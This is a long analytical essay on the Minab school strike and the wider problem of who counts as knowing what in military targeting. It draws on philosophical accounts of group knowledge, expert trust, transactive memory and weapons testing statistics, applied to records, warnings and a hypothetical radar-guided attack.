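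Software that draws on an old record can also make the record look better supported than it is. Suppose an officer finds the building listed as a base in MIDB and again among Maven's suggestions. If Maven took the label from MIDB, the officer has one source that looks like two. A compass error that shifts all three of a navigator's bearings creates the same problem. This is a risk of the arrangement, but the reporting does not establish that an officer made this mistake over Minab.

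Whether AI would have done better depends less on what a system can do than on whether someone set it to check old fixed targets and whether anyone had to respond to the result. A program that searched public listings could well have found the school, but Maven could already use open sources and the school was still hit.

### Who still knew in 2026

Whether the US military had distributed knowledge that it was about to hit a school depends on what the analyst still knew seven years later. Someone at Central Command knew which building the coordinates referred to. If the analyst was still serving, remembered the site, and had good grounds to think the school was still there, then what the two of them knew together implied that the military was about to hit a school, as in the example with buildings A and B.

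But the analyst may have left or forgotten about one building among many. If so, only the note remained, and a note does not rule out any possibility for anyone until someone reads it. The note and the planner's knowledge therefore did not amount to distributed knowledge in the logical sense. The military had dispersed knowledge, meaning pieces held by people or in records, which nobody had put together. Whether the organization itself knows what is in an unread record depends on the theory of group knowledge one accepts.

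The later reviews make this harder to judge. The reviewers may have seen a school and failed to change the record, missed it in the images, or checked only that the paperwork was in order. If any of them recognized the school, more people could have warned the planners. Otherwise, the 2019 note matters more, because it may have been the military's only record of the school.

Written records preserve what an organization knows when people forget or resign, but they are a poor substitute for a person who remembers. An analyst who heard in February 2026 that war was close might have thought of the school in the old naval base and called someone. A note helps only if somebody looks for it, and the target developers had no reason to look for one about a school in a place they believed was a base.

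The military had employed people whose job was partly to look for such things. According to Harici, Central Command's staff of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten to one full-time employee before the war. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped its work updating the no-strike lists. He said it was well known that the list was out of date. No one can know whether a larger staff would have found this school, but they would have been among the few people with a reason to check.

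### A lost note and a bypassed warning

There were other chances to avoid the mistake besides the note. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relayed CNN's reporting, the platform used to develop targets contained alerts that the intelligence was old and needed checking. A senior officer also had to approve each target before it went on a strike list. CNN's sources said that senior commanders, under pressure to supply targets quickly, bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

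The note identified the building as a school, but the people who needed it never saw it. The warning did reach the people making the decision, but it did not mention a school. It was only that the record might no longer be accurate. In the logician's terms, a reader of the note could have ruled out the situation in which the building was a base. The warning did not justify ruling that out, but it gave the commanders good reason to reopen the situation in which the building was not a base, so they were in a position to know that they did not know what was there.

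A lost note is therefore a failure to pass on knowledge, which connecting the databases would have helped to prevent. Connecting them would not have helped with the bypassed warning, which was already in the right place, because the failure there was not acting on a known gap in knowledge.

The two also differ in who is to blame. It would be unfair to blame a commander for not reading a note in a tool that did not feed the database, though it might be fair to blame whoever left the tools unconnected for years. Bypassing a warning, by contrast, is a decision, and people can be at fault for going ahead when they should have known they were taking a serious risk, as Miller argues about leaders who deploy unpredictable weapons. Legal liability is a separate question.

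In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times recalled that the military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. They had at least some excuse for assuming this, but if CNN's sources are right, the commanders in 2026 had much less, because the warnings on the records contradicted that assumption.

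In the commanders' defense, a warning that appears on nearly every record is not very informative. If 1,000 old records carry the same alert and one of them describes a school, commanders can't use the alert to find that one. They may also have thought that delay would be dangerous, since missile launchers that survived the first day could fire at US forces.

That is a good reason to check mobile targets first, but a weak reason to attack unchecked fixed ones on the same day. Waiting may have had some military disadvantage, since occupants and equipment can leave a building, but the low priority that delayed checking the naval base could also have delayed bombing it.

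Even a quick look might have been enough here. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare one fixed site with a recent image, checking 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, or a single 12-hour shift for 28 analysts. A proper update takes longer, and those analysts were busy with other targets. But The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, so a basic check of the fixed sites would probably have taken days rather than months.

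### What Central Command has changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

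The new checks are a real improvement in cases like the lost note. They look for contradictions such as when the planner believes that a building is a barracks and another source shows that it is a school. They would probably have flagged the building in Minab, since the school was in public listings. They do not depend on an analyst having written a note or on anyone finding it. But they work less well for sites with few public traces, such as a clinic that opened last month, where an unconnected note might still be the only evidence.

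Even with the improvement, Maven cannot correct the official records in MIDB, so a false label stays in the database until a person changes it. Anyone who uses the database without Maven can repeat the mistake, and reviewers in Maven may face the same contradiction repeatedly. The reported changes also do not include a link between the analyst's tool and the database.

The bypassed warning is harder to fix with software, because a flag is another warning that people can bypass, though it is more useful than an alert about age. If 5 of 1,000 site records are wrong, and the software flags 95 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the rest, it will flag about 5 wrong records and 50 correct ones. Analysts can check those 55 sites much faster than all 1,000. But only about one flag in eleven marks a wrong record, and a commander in a hurry who has seen ten false alarms may well ignore the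 next flag.

The stricter procedures for refreshing targets could prevent this if commanders can no longer approve a target before someone has resolved the flag. According to CNN, a senior officer already had to approve each target in February, and that did not help. A stronger rule would keep a fixed site off the strike list until an analyst had looked at a recent image of it. If commanders need exceptions, the rule could require them to record a reason for each site, which would at least make it harder to bypass a thousand warnings at once.

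Central Command's handling of the investigation has made it harder for others to learn from the strike. After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a final review that brings together all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with the people involved. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the review, and that the failures went back years and needed further study. That may justify delaying a public report, but commanders were still launching strikes on Iran, and some of them could have used what the interviews revealed.

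## When a group counts as knowing something

The analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab never reached the people who chose the targets. Whether the US military still knew about the school depends on what it takes for a group to know something, and philosophers disagree about this. This also matters for the argument that nobody controls the radar attack, because that argument's third premise is that only knowledge held by one person counts. If a group can know something that none of its members knows, that premise may be false.

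Accounts of group knowledge fall into three main kinds. On a *summative* account, a group knows only what enough of its members know. On a *joint acceptance* account, the members must jointly commit to a view. On a *functional* account, the group must produce true information and use it, regardless of who is aware of it.

In the radar attack, the group might know each of the six facts and still miss what follows from two of them. The engineer knows that dust makes a tall load look like an antenna (F4), and the operator knows that dust is blowing over loaded trucks (F5). Together these imply that the munition may well dive at a truck. An account of group knowledge therefore has to cover both whether the group knows each fact and whether it knows about this danger.

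### Adding up what the members know

The simplest summative account goes back to the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who argued in 1975 that talk about a group's beliefs is an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. If the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, for example, then all or most industrial workers are. Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, states the matching view of knowledge:

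- A group knows that *p* if and only if all or most of its members know that *p*.

He then revises it in several steps. A government can know something because a few ministers know it, even if most civil servants do not. So he counts only *operative* members, who have the authority to make the group's decisions, and requires a "significant number" of them, which in some groups is just one person.

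Secrets are also a problem. If every member knows something but keeps quiet for fear of ridicule, none of them can count on the others to act, and the group can't use what they know. Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, makes a similar point with the emperor's new clothes, according to a review of his 2022 book, *Knowing Science*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Everyone knows that the emperor is naked, but there is no social knowledge of it.

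Finally, two groups can have the same members. Kallestrup imagines seven students who make up both a library committee and a squash club. They all know that the library is short of textbooks, but it would be odd to credit the squash club with this knowledge, since nothing a squash club does could depend on it. With all the repairs, the account reads:

- A group knows that *p* if and only if a significant number of its operative members know, in their role as members, both that *p* and that the other operative members know it.

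At the start of the radar attack, only one of the six people knows each fact, so on Quinton's version the group knows none of them. On the repaired version, if the commander is the only operative member, the group knows the purpose of the attack (F6) because the commander does. The engineer and the tester have no authority over the launch, so what they know doesn't count. Nobody knows about the danger to the trucks, so the group doesn't know about it on either version.

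Kallestrup thinks that even the repaired account is sometimes wrong. In his example, a jury hears convincing evidence that a driver is guilty. Every juror has also heard from a usually reliable source that the driver was at home, which is false. The judge tells the jurors to ignore this because it is hearsay. Kallestrup concludes that the jury knows the driver is guilty although no juror does, since each juror personally has a reason for doubt. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to this kind of case, arguing that the rule against hearsay protects fair procedure and does not affect what anyone knows. Kallestrup replies that a criminal court can form a view only within its own rules.

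For weapons, Lackey's position is more convincing. Suppose a targeting board's rules exclude anything from the open internet, and every member has seen a web page suggesting that a barracks is now a school. Even if the page is wrong, it would be reckless to say the board knows the building is a barracks when every member has a reason to check.

### Accepting a view together

Margaret Gilbert, Raimo Tuomela and Frederick Schmitt base group knowledge on what the members do together. In Kallestrup's summary, a group jointly accepts *p* when it is common knowledge that each member has openly expressed a willingness to let *p* stand as the group's view. In another version, each member openly commits to accepting *p* jointly on condition that the others do too. Joint acceptance gives the group something like a belief. For the group to know *p*, *p* must also be true and the group must have good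 reasons for it. On Schmitt's view, something is the group's reason only if all the members would openly be willing to accept it as the group's reason.

A group can hold a view without its members having to hold it personally. Gilbert describes an appointment committee that settles on one applicant as the best qualified, although this applicant was nobody's first choice.

The people in the radar attack have not jointly accepted anything, so their group knows none of the six facts. The group could come to know them through a video call in which each person stated a fact and everyone agreed to accept the full list. (Common knowledge is impossible over an unreliable connection, so the definition has to allow something slightly weaker.) But the group still would not know about the danger to the trucks until someone on the call drew that conclusion and the others accepted it.

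Lackey worries that on these accounts a group can accept or ignore evidence because it is convenient, since accepting something, unlike believing it, is voluntary. Some defenders answer that only reasons connected with the truth may count toward the group's knowledge. Another answer is that evidence the group should have had can defeat its reasons even if the members chose to ignore it. Both answers seem right, and they would stop a staff under time pressure from gaining knowledge by agreeing to treat old records as current. But an outsider who sees only the signed target list can't tell whether the staff agreed to it for reasons connected with the truth or for convenience.

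### Bird's functional account

Bird doesn't require the members to agree on anything. Bird (2014), in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, draws on distributed cognition and the sociology of Émile Durkheim to ask when a collection of people forms a group that can know. In his view, people who depend on one another's specialized work can form one, and his main example is science. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote the conditions he had set out in 2010. Put more simply, they are:

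- The group characteristically produces statements that can be true or false.
- It has mechanisms whose function is to make these statements true, or at least more likely to be true.
- The statements feed into the group's actions or its further thinking.

Scientists publish papers, reviewers check them, and policymakers and other scientists use the results. *Knowing Science*, another review of the 2022 book, by Ross, shows part of the motive for a functional view of group knowledge. Bird holds that evidence in modern science comes from instruments, automated analysis and many specialist authors, and rarely includes a report of what anyone saw. Søren Harnow Klausen's liberal account is also functional and does not rely on joint intentions either.

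In her criticism of Bird, Lackey attributes a further condition to him, that the information must be accessible to the members who need it. Povich accepts and defends this version in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. Hiller and Randall don't accept it, citing Bird's later remark that accessibility isn't essential. Bird says there that the knowledge must be able to play a role in what the group does, and that accessibility is the main way to achieve this.

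The staff behind the radar attack fit the three conditions fairly well. They write target folders and test reports, they have ways of catching mistakes, and commanders act on the results. So on Bird's account, the group probably knows F1, F2, F3 and F6, provided that these are recorded where the people who need them can find them. On the same account, it probably doesn't know F4 and F5 if the engineer and the operator have told nobody. Bird describes a reclusive scientist, Dr Q, who dies without publishing her results, and he denies that science knows what she knew. Similarly, the engineer's warning about dust isn't part of what the group knows until the engineer writes it down.

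This assumes that the six people belong to one group. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* questions whether some specialist communities in philosophy are integrated enough for accounts like Bird's, and the engineer and the operator may have even less contact than two philosophers. Hiller and Randall require little of a group. In one of their examples, three people who walk their dogs in the same park become a group, with some knowledge of its own, once they exchange phone numbers so they can check on each other. Kallestrup requires members to fill connected roles and share a purpose, and denies that science as a whole qualifies. The six could probably meet either set of requirements, since each has a role in getting the weapon to work and using it.

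### Police officers who never compare notes

Lackey describes a case that counts against treating accessible information as group knowledge. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another saw the boy that morning in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third has seen a seven-year-old in such a T-shirt walking with a man in a park. The officers could easily have combined this information by talking, but they never did. If accessible information were enough, the department would already know that the boy in the park is probably the missing boy, which seems wrong.

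Hiller and Randall agree that the department doesn't know, and conclude that accessibility is not enough for group knowledge. The department lacks a way of combining the reports that suits its aim of finding missing children. If officers had to enter their reports into a central computer that matched them and printed the result, then on Hiller and Randall's view the department would know, even if nobody had read the printout. If the computer broke down without anyone noticing, the department would not know, even though nothing in any officer's mind had changed.

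Hiller and Randall also deny that accessibility is necessary. They imagine a thousand people who each memorize a different thousand digits of pi and list their names in the order of their digits. Together they have the first million digits, which no one person could memorize, and Hiller and Randall are willing to call this knowledge. If someone burned the list, the group would lose that knowledge.

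Kallestrup objected that on such a view, a club set up to collect information from Wikipedia would already know everything on it. Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and “Epistemic Explosion”*, responded by adding a condition. Their account now requires at least the following:

- The group has a structure for gathering or combining information about *p*.
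- This structure is working properly with respect to *p*.
- The group possesses *p*. Either it has stored *p* in its archives, its devices or its members' memories in such a way that it can use *p* in at least some situations, or *p* follows from what it has stored in a way that is easily apparent to the group.

On this account, the group behind the radar attack may well know each of the six facts, because it can store facts in its members' memories, among other places, and most of the six are somebody's job to know. It does not know about the danger to the trucks. The danger follows from F4 and F5, but this isn't apparent to anyone. The engineer and the operator, like the officers, never compare notes, and the organization has no structure that brings the two facts together.

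### A forgotten paper, a divided proof and an automatic ship

The accounts disagree more clearly about three other cases. In Bird's best-known example, a scientist, Dr N, publishes a finding in a peer-reviewed journal. After some years, Dr N and the journal's referees and readers have all died or forgotten the finding. Later, Professor O needs a result from that field, searches the indexes and finds the paper. Bird holds that science knew the finding all along. Kallestrup argues that science didn't know it while nobody remembered it, though it could have come to know it again. Hiller and Randall side with Bird on at least some findings, since scientists keep journals and indexes so that others can recover forgotten results.

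In another of Bird's cases, a physicist shows that *p*, and a mathematician proves that if *p*, then *q*. They don't discuss their progress, but they have written the last step in advance and told an assistant to publish the paper only if both parts arrive. When the paper appears, neither researcher knows that they have proved *q*. Kallestrup accepts that the team knows *q*, because its members planned the arrangement and each did their part knowingly.

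The radar attack closely matches this case, except that it has no counterpart to the assistant. The operator knows that dust and loaded trucks are present (*p*), and the engineer knows that if they are, the munition may dive at a truck (if *p*, then *q*).

The third case is a crew that knows its ship's position although no member does. Hiller and Randall describe the USS Palau this way, but they are wrong about the real ship, because its plotter saw the position on the chart. A better example would be a ship on which a machine collects the bearings, calculates the position and steers, while the crew only maintain the sights.

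| Account | Dr N's forgotten finding | The divided proof | The automatic ship | The danger to the trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Joint acceptance | Not known during the gap | Known if the team agreed to stand by the result | Known if the crew agreed to stand by the machine | Not known |
| Bird | Known | Known | Known | Known only if accessibility is enough |
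| Kallestrup | Not known during the gap | Known | Doubtful, because he leaves out devices that are not part of anyone's thinking | Not known |
| Hiller and Randall | Known, at least in some such cases | Probably known | Known | Not known |

Some of these verdicts are extrapolations, since not everyone in the table has discussed every case. But the last column is fairly secure, because even philosophers who disagree sharply about Dr N would nearly all say that the group behind the radar attack does not know about the danger.

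Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, don't think any of these accounts is the only correct one. A company may know something through its directors, a committee through a joint commitment, and science through its journals. This is a sensible description of how people talk. For the control of weapons, though, a group's knowledge has to help in deciding whether to attack, and Lackey's objections are mostly about this.

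### Whether a group can act on what no member knows

Lackey's argument about action, as Povich sets it out for Dr N's finding, runs as follows:

1. If someone knows something, it is rational, as far as their evidence goes, for them to act as if it is true. This holds for groups too.
2. A group acts only if at least one member does something that contributes to the act.
3. After Dr N's death, no scientist is aware of the finding.
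4. So if science acted as if the finding were true, for example by approving a drug that depends on it, the people contributing would have no idea of the reason, and they would be right only by luck.
5. Acting in this way is not rational, so science does not know the finding.

Povich replies that "act as if" is ambiguous. People act *on* what they know when the knowledge helps to bring about the act, and merely *in accordance with* it when the act fits the knowledge by coincidence. Someone might know that a bridge is unsafe but stay off it only because they prefer the view on another route. They have the knowledge but don't act on it. So the first premise should cover only acting on knowledge, and then the luck in the fourth step doesn't show that science lacks knowledge.

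Povich also describes how science could act on the forgotten finding. A reliable program searches old papers for sound results and passes Dr N's finding to another program, which recommends a drug. A member clicks "approve" without having heard of the finding. The group does seem to act on information that no member has, and Povich shows that group knowledge without a knowing member is possible. But his example needs two programs that the original case did not include. Without them, the paper influences nothing until Professor O comes along.

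Lackey herself considers an automated case, in which the 47 members of a United Nations commission enter data into a computer that calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this finding to a newspaper. None of the members knows about the rise. Lackey doubts that the computer's message is an action by the commission, any more than an automatic door performs an action when it opens. If the members were asked to vote on extra funding for programs for Latinos, they would vote no because they would see no reason for it.

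Hiller and Randall answer that a surprise vote is the wrong test, because a person caught off guard may also fail to use what they know. The commission could have decided beforehand to fund the programs if the birth rate was rising, and then an intern could press the button without seeing the data. This works for decisions people can reduce to a rule in advance. But a commander deciding whether to launch is more like the members in the surprise vote, because the commander has to weigh things nobody has put into a rule. If the group's knowledge has no effect in that situation, it does not help with control.

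Kallestrup has a better answer for the divided proof. The physicist and the mathematician each act on something they know when they send in their parts, and they planned how the parts would fit together, so the team's act is no accident. He thinks Lackey's objection succeeds against Bird's view of Dr N, because nothing any living scientist knows would explain an act that relied on the paper.

### Whether a group can ignore its own evidence

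The other objection is about counter-evidence, which philosophers call a *defeater*. A person can lose knowledge by acquiring good evidence against it, even if that evidence is misleading. Lackey extends the story of Dr N. After the finding is forgotten, nearly all scientists come to believe the opposite. They teach it, publish it and approve drugs that depend on it. If science still knows Dr N's finding, then it knows one thing while believing and acting on the opposite, which Lackey thinks would put it outside the realm of rationality altogether.

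But if the new belief destroys the old knowledge, two problems follow. Science would know much less than people think, because some scientists hold contrary beliefs about almost everything. Members' beliefs could also destroy the group's knowledge even though the group can know something without its members believing it, and this difference looks arbitrary.

Povich reverses the first part, suggesting that Dr N's paper may defeat the new belief. On one theory of justification, a belief loses its support if the believer had another reliable method available that would have led to a different belief. Science had such a method available because it could have searched its own journals. Povich also allows that if other published papers support the mistaken belief, they may cancel out Dr N's. Hiller and Randall reject the charge of arbitrariness because members' minds did support the finding when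 Dr N discovered it. They readily accept the conclusion that science knows less than people think.

These replies show that Bird's view is consistent, but Povich's reply is uncomfortable when applied to a target list. It gives a good reason to criticize an organization that acts on a false record when a true one is available, but it also lets the organization count as knowing the truth while attacking on the basis of the falsehood. People want those who use weapons to know things partly because knowledge normally corrects mistakes. Knowledge that stays in the files while everyone acts on the opposite doesn't do this, so Lackey's objection keeps most of its force in the case of weapons.

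### What "accessible" has to mean for weapons

Lackey compares science after Dr N's death to a person whose desk holds an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. The person is in a position to know about the crime but does not know about it. Povich objects that this comparison assumes what Lackey has to prove. He would instead compare Dr N's paper to a memory that a person has but isn't thinking about.

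A memory, unlike a letter, tends to come to mind when it is needed. Someone about to pour coffee for a friend may remember, without searching, that the friend doesn't drink it. A record in an organization is like a memory if doing the job brings it up, without anyone having to decide to open it. For weapons, a record should therefore count as accessible only if the person deciding could find it in the time available without already knowing what to look for.

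The person deciding is whoever can still stop the attack at that stage, such as the target developer, commander or operator. It doesn't help them if a colleague in another agency could open the file.

Groups differ greatly in how long they can wait for information. Scientists could wait years for Professor O. Hiller and Randall even allow that a group knows what is in its archives while a network failure keeps everyone out of them, which is reasonable for a research institute. But if a munition can circle for 20 minutes and the network will be down for a day, the operator is no better off than if the archive did not exist.

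The last part of the requirement is the hardest to meet. Professor O found Dr N's paper because she was working on something that needed it and knew which field to search. The operator in the radar attack has no reason to search for "dust". The officer next to the captain of the Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude on a display in front of him, but did not check it because he had no reason to doubt what he heard. Staff can deal with this by filing warnings under details the decision-maker already has, such as the name of the weapon, the weather or the coordinates. A good test is whether someone who firmly believed the opposite of what a warning says would still come across it during normal work.

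Sending people everything would not meet the requirement either. If a search by coordinates returns 400 notes and each takes half a minute to read, reading them all takes more than three hours. The organization has to put the few notes that could change the decision at the top, so someone must already have thought about which ones those are.

None of this applies to information that takes effect without anyone reading it, such as a software check that prevents the munition from diving in dust.

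### The note about the school

By this standard, the note about the school in Minab was not accessible. The people developing targets could have found it only by searching a separate tool for a school they had no reason to suspect was there.

On the summative and joint acceptance accounts, the people who planned the attack did not know as a group that the building was a school. Kallestrup would presumably agree, unless someone involved still remembered that it was. Bird's account could give a different answer if "accessible" meant only that somebody in the military could have opened the file. But Bird also requires that a group's statements feed into what it does, and the note did not meet that condition, at least in targeting.

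Hiller and Randall imagine a very similar case, in which a clue sits in a police archive that officers consult only when they think they need it, without the systematic searches that are normal in research. They deny that the police know the clue, even though a scientific community would know the contents of an equally accessible journal. The same reasoning suggests that the military did not know about the school. The office that used the analyst's tool might have known, if its staff searched the tool as part of their work, but it was not choosing the targets.

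Hiller and Randall's newer condition fits the case less well because it depends on what information the group itself possesses. For the control of weapons, it matters more whether a person can reach the information. The military owned the note, but the people who needed it could not get to it, while anyone with a browser could have found the school in public listings that belonged to others.

Saying that the military did not know about the school does not excuse it. Hiller and Randall point out that a police department can be at fault for *not* knowing where a missing child is, if it has failed to set up a way to combine its officers' reports. An organization that does not connect its records of schools to its records of targets is open to the same criticism. Saying that the military failed to connect its records also seems more accurate than saying that it knew about the school and attacked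 it anyway.

### The price of denying the third premise

A summative account offers little help against the premise that only knowledge held by one person counts. It does allow a group to know a list of facts that no member knows in full. Suppose three officers decide together. The first and second know F1, the second and third know F4, and the first and third know F5. On Quinton's version, the group knows all three facts because most of the officers know each one, although no officer knows all three. But the group knows about a danger that follows from all the facts only if most of its members have worked it out, and then those members know about it themselves.

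If a group knows something by jointly accepting it, the premise is false, but the members have to communicate a lot to share the facts and openly agree to them. By then the commander has usually heard all the facts too. If hearing them from the others is enough for the commander to know them, then one person has the knowledge, and there was no need to appeal to the group.

The premise is easiest to deny on Bird's account, especially if a record counts as known when somebody could find it. But an organization can then know exactly what is wrong with an attack while everyone who could stop it is unaware. Group knowledge of that kind would formally satisfy the knowledge condition without making anyone safer.

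Kallestrup's account and Hiller and Randall's are more useful, because they count a group as knowing a conclusion when it has a working arrangement for getting from the separate facts to that conclusion. This would be a reasonable standard for weapons if it also required the conclusion to arrive in time for the decision. But somebody has to set up the arrangement before the attack, so it covers only the combinations of facts that somebody thought might matter. It also yields knowledge *that* something is so, which will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that at least one person must understand what the weapon can do.

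Even someone who accepts this consequence can't use it to defend the radar attack, which has no such arrangement. The third premise may be false as a general claim, but in this attack no person or group knows about the danger to the trucks. The attack needs something that combines the engineer's fact with the operator's before the launch, as the assistant does in the divided proof. A program could do this if somebody had thought of dust in advance. A person who understood both facts could also do it, and might notice a combination that nobody had planned for, but would then know about the danger individually.

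## Relying on engineers and testers

The commander in the radar attack isn't expected to study how dust affects a camera, but could hear about the danger from somebody else and call off the launch. The second premise of the argument that nobody controls the attack is that no single person has all the necessary knowledge. If people can know something by trusting the specialists who found it out, a well-informed commander would make that premise false, whichever account of group knowledge is right.

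### Knowing something on other people's evidence

*Epistemic dependence* means basing a belief on someone else's reasons, which one cannot check oneself. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is often the most rational way to form a belief. In his formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that *p*.

A commander who accepts a tester's claim about a classifier relies on reasons to trust the tester rather than on evidence for the claim. Learning that the tester ran careful trials gives the commander more reason to trust the tester, but it doesn't change the evidence about the classifier. A chain of people who trust one another therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

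Hardwig denies that responsible laypeople should check everything for themselves. Nobody has the time or talent to master every field, so anyone who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A commander who rejected the tester's figure after reading a machine vision textbook for an evening would probably make a worse decision. Laypeople can raise objections, but Hardwig leaves experts to judge whether those objections are sound. The main exception is when there is reason to think the expert is biased or dishonest.

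Hardwig uses a particle physics experiment to show that such beliefs can amount to knowledge. The report on the experiment had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the report had been worked out. If knowledge requires having all the evidence oneself, then none of these physicists knew the result.

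Hardwig then sets out a chain of five people. It fits the radar attack if two more staff officers join in:

- A, the engineer, knows that a loaded truck can look like a radar vehicle in dust.
- B, the operator, knows that dust is blowing over loaded trucks.
- C, a weapons officer, learns about the problem from A and works out that the munition is unsafe over traffic in dust.
- D, a staff officer, listens to B and C and works out that today's launch would endanger the drivers.
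- E, the commander, learns this from D.

None of them has all the evidence. Hardwig offers two ways to describe what they know. Perhaps D and E know about the danger "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and maybe without fully understanding it. Or perhaps nobody can say "I know", and only the community of five knows. He thinks the second description may be easier to accept, because it preserves the principle that whoever knows something understands it and has evidence for it.

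For the control of weapons, vicarious knowledge is more useful, because the commander can act on it and call off the launch. Calling it knowledge also fits how people talk. We say that a passenger who has read the timetable knows when the train leaves, even if she has no idea how the railway planned it.

But the radar attack has no C or D, so the warning never reaches the commander.

### Deciding whom to trust

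In a 1991 paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, Hardwig added that the expert must be honest, competent, careful and realistic about the limits of their own knowledge. Being realistic about those limits matters a lot for weapons, because an honest and careful tester may still think that a test result from clear air holds in all weather.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, quotes Hardwig's remark in that paper that trust must be "at least partially blind". He thinks this gives up too much, because someone who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have good reasons to prefer one expert to another. He lists five kinds of evidence for this. Suppose the manufacturer's engineer tells the commander that the munition is safe in light dust, and the army's tester disagrees:

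| Kind of evidence | What the commander could look for |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether the engineer has an answer to each of the tester's points |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether other engineers side with one of them |
| Assessments by people who can judge the experts | Qualifications, or the opinion of a senior scientist |
| Interests and biases | Whether either of them gains if the army buys the munition |
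| Track record | How often each has been right about earlier weapons |

Agreement among engineers can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so counting them adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Similarly, if ten engineers have formed their opinions from the same test report, their agreement adds little to the report. A track record can also mislead, because it may be about an earlier version of the software.

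Goldman's advice helps when the person deciding can see that experts disagree. In the radar attack, the commander has one figure from one tester, sees no disagreement, and has no reason to look for a second opinion.

### Knowing who knows

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who live or work together develop a *transactive memory*. Each remembers different things and knows roughly who remembers what. One partner in a couple may remember birthdays while the other remembers how the boiler works, so neither has to remember both.

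Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested the idea in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991) with 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. They paired some people with their own partners and others with strangers. Each pair studied the same material without talking, and each person later wrote down what they remembered. The researchers told some pairs how to divide the work, for example by having one person remember the items about food and the other those about history. The real couples remembered more than the pairs of strangers without such instructions, but less with them, probably because the instructions disrupted an unspoken division of labor the couples already had.

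Military staffs can be like either kind of pair. A commander who reorganizes an experienced staff may destroy useful knowledge of whom to ask. But the engineer and the operator are strangers, so they would probably benefit from an explicit rule, such as one that gives the operator a name and telephone number for questions about the classifier.

Training people together also helps. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) found that groups that had trained together to assemble a radio later remembered more of the procedure and built better radios than groups whose members had trained separately. Armed forces that move people to new posts every few years keep losing this advantage.

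Even people on a well-organized team have to notice that there is something to ask. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article by the roboticist Missy Cummings in Technology and Society, describes how two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know this. The second controller could have asked the first, who was sitting a few seats away, but the fighter pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Similarly, the operator in the radar attack could have the engineer's number and never call it, because seeing a dusty road would not prompt a question about software.

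### What 300 clean trials show

Commanders rarely talk to testers. More often they see a certificate or a line in a brief. Suppose the engineers improve the classifier, and the tester tries the new version on 300 trucks in clear air without a single mistake. If the trials are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

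*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If it were higher, a run this good would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The same formula works for other numbers of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

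Test trials can easily fail to be independent. If the tester used 30 trucks and photographed each one ten times from nearly the same angle, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would.

The certificate gives the commander a better version of F3, the error rate in tested conditions, but not F4, what makes the classifier fail. A clean result is less informative about F4 than a bad one, because a tester who sees two mistakes in 100 can examine the two pictures and look for a cause. A few dusty trials would not help much either. If 10 of the 300 trials had been in dust and the classifier had passed all of them, its error rate in dust could still be as high as 26 percent.

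Whether the certificate applies depends on F5, today's dust and traffic, which the operator can see. The tester could make this easier to judge by stating the conditions in terms the operator can check, such as visibility in meters and the height of the loads. But the tester has to know which conditions matter. A tester who didn't know about the dust problem might record the temperature and the time of day and leave out the dust. The engineer's knowledge is therefore needed both to design the trials and to write down their limits.

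### Certifying weapons instead of supervising them

Cummings would rely on tests much more heavily. A former US Navy fighter pilot, she argues in Technology and Society that the debate should move from meaningful human control to "meaningful human certification". People under fire make poor decisions, she says, and even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to react. She would therefore have people make the important decisions earlier. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove that the weapon can find and attack such a target better than a person could.

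Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes this test for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. For moving targets, a weapon would have to be significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If one ever were, she believes armed forces would be obliged to use it. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

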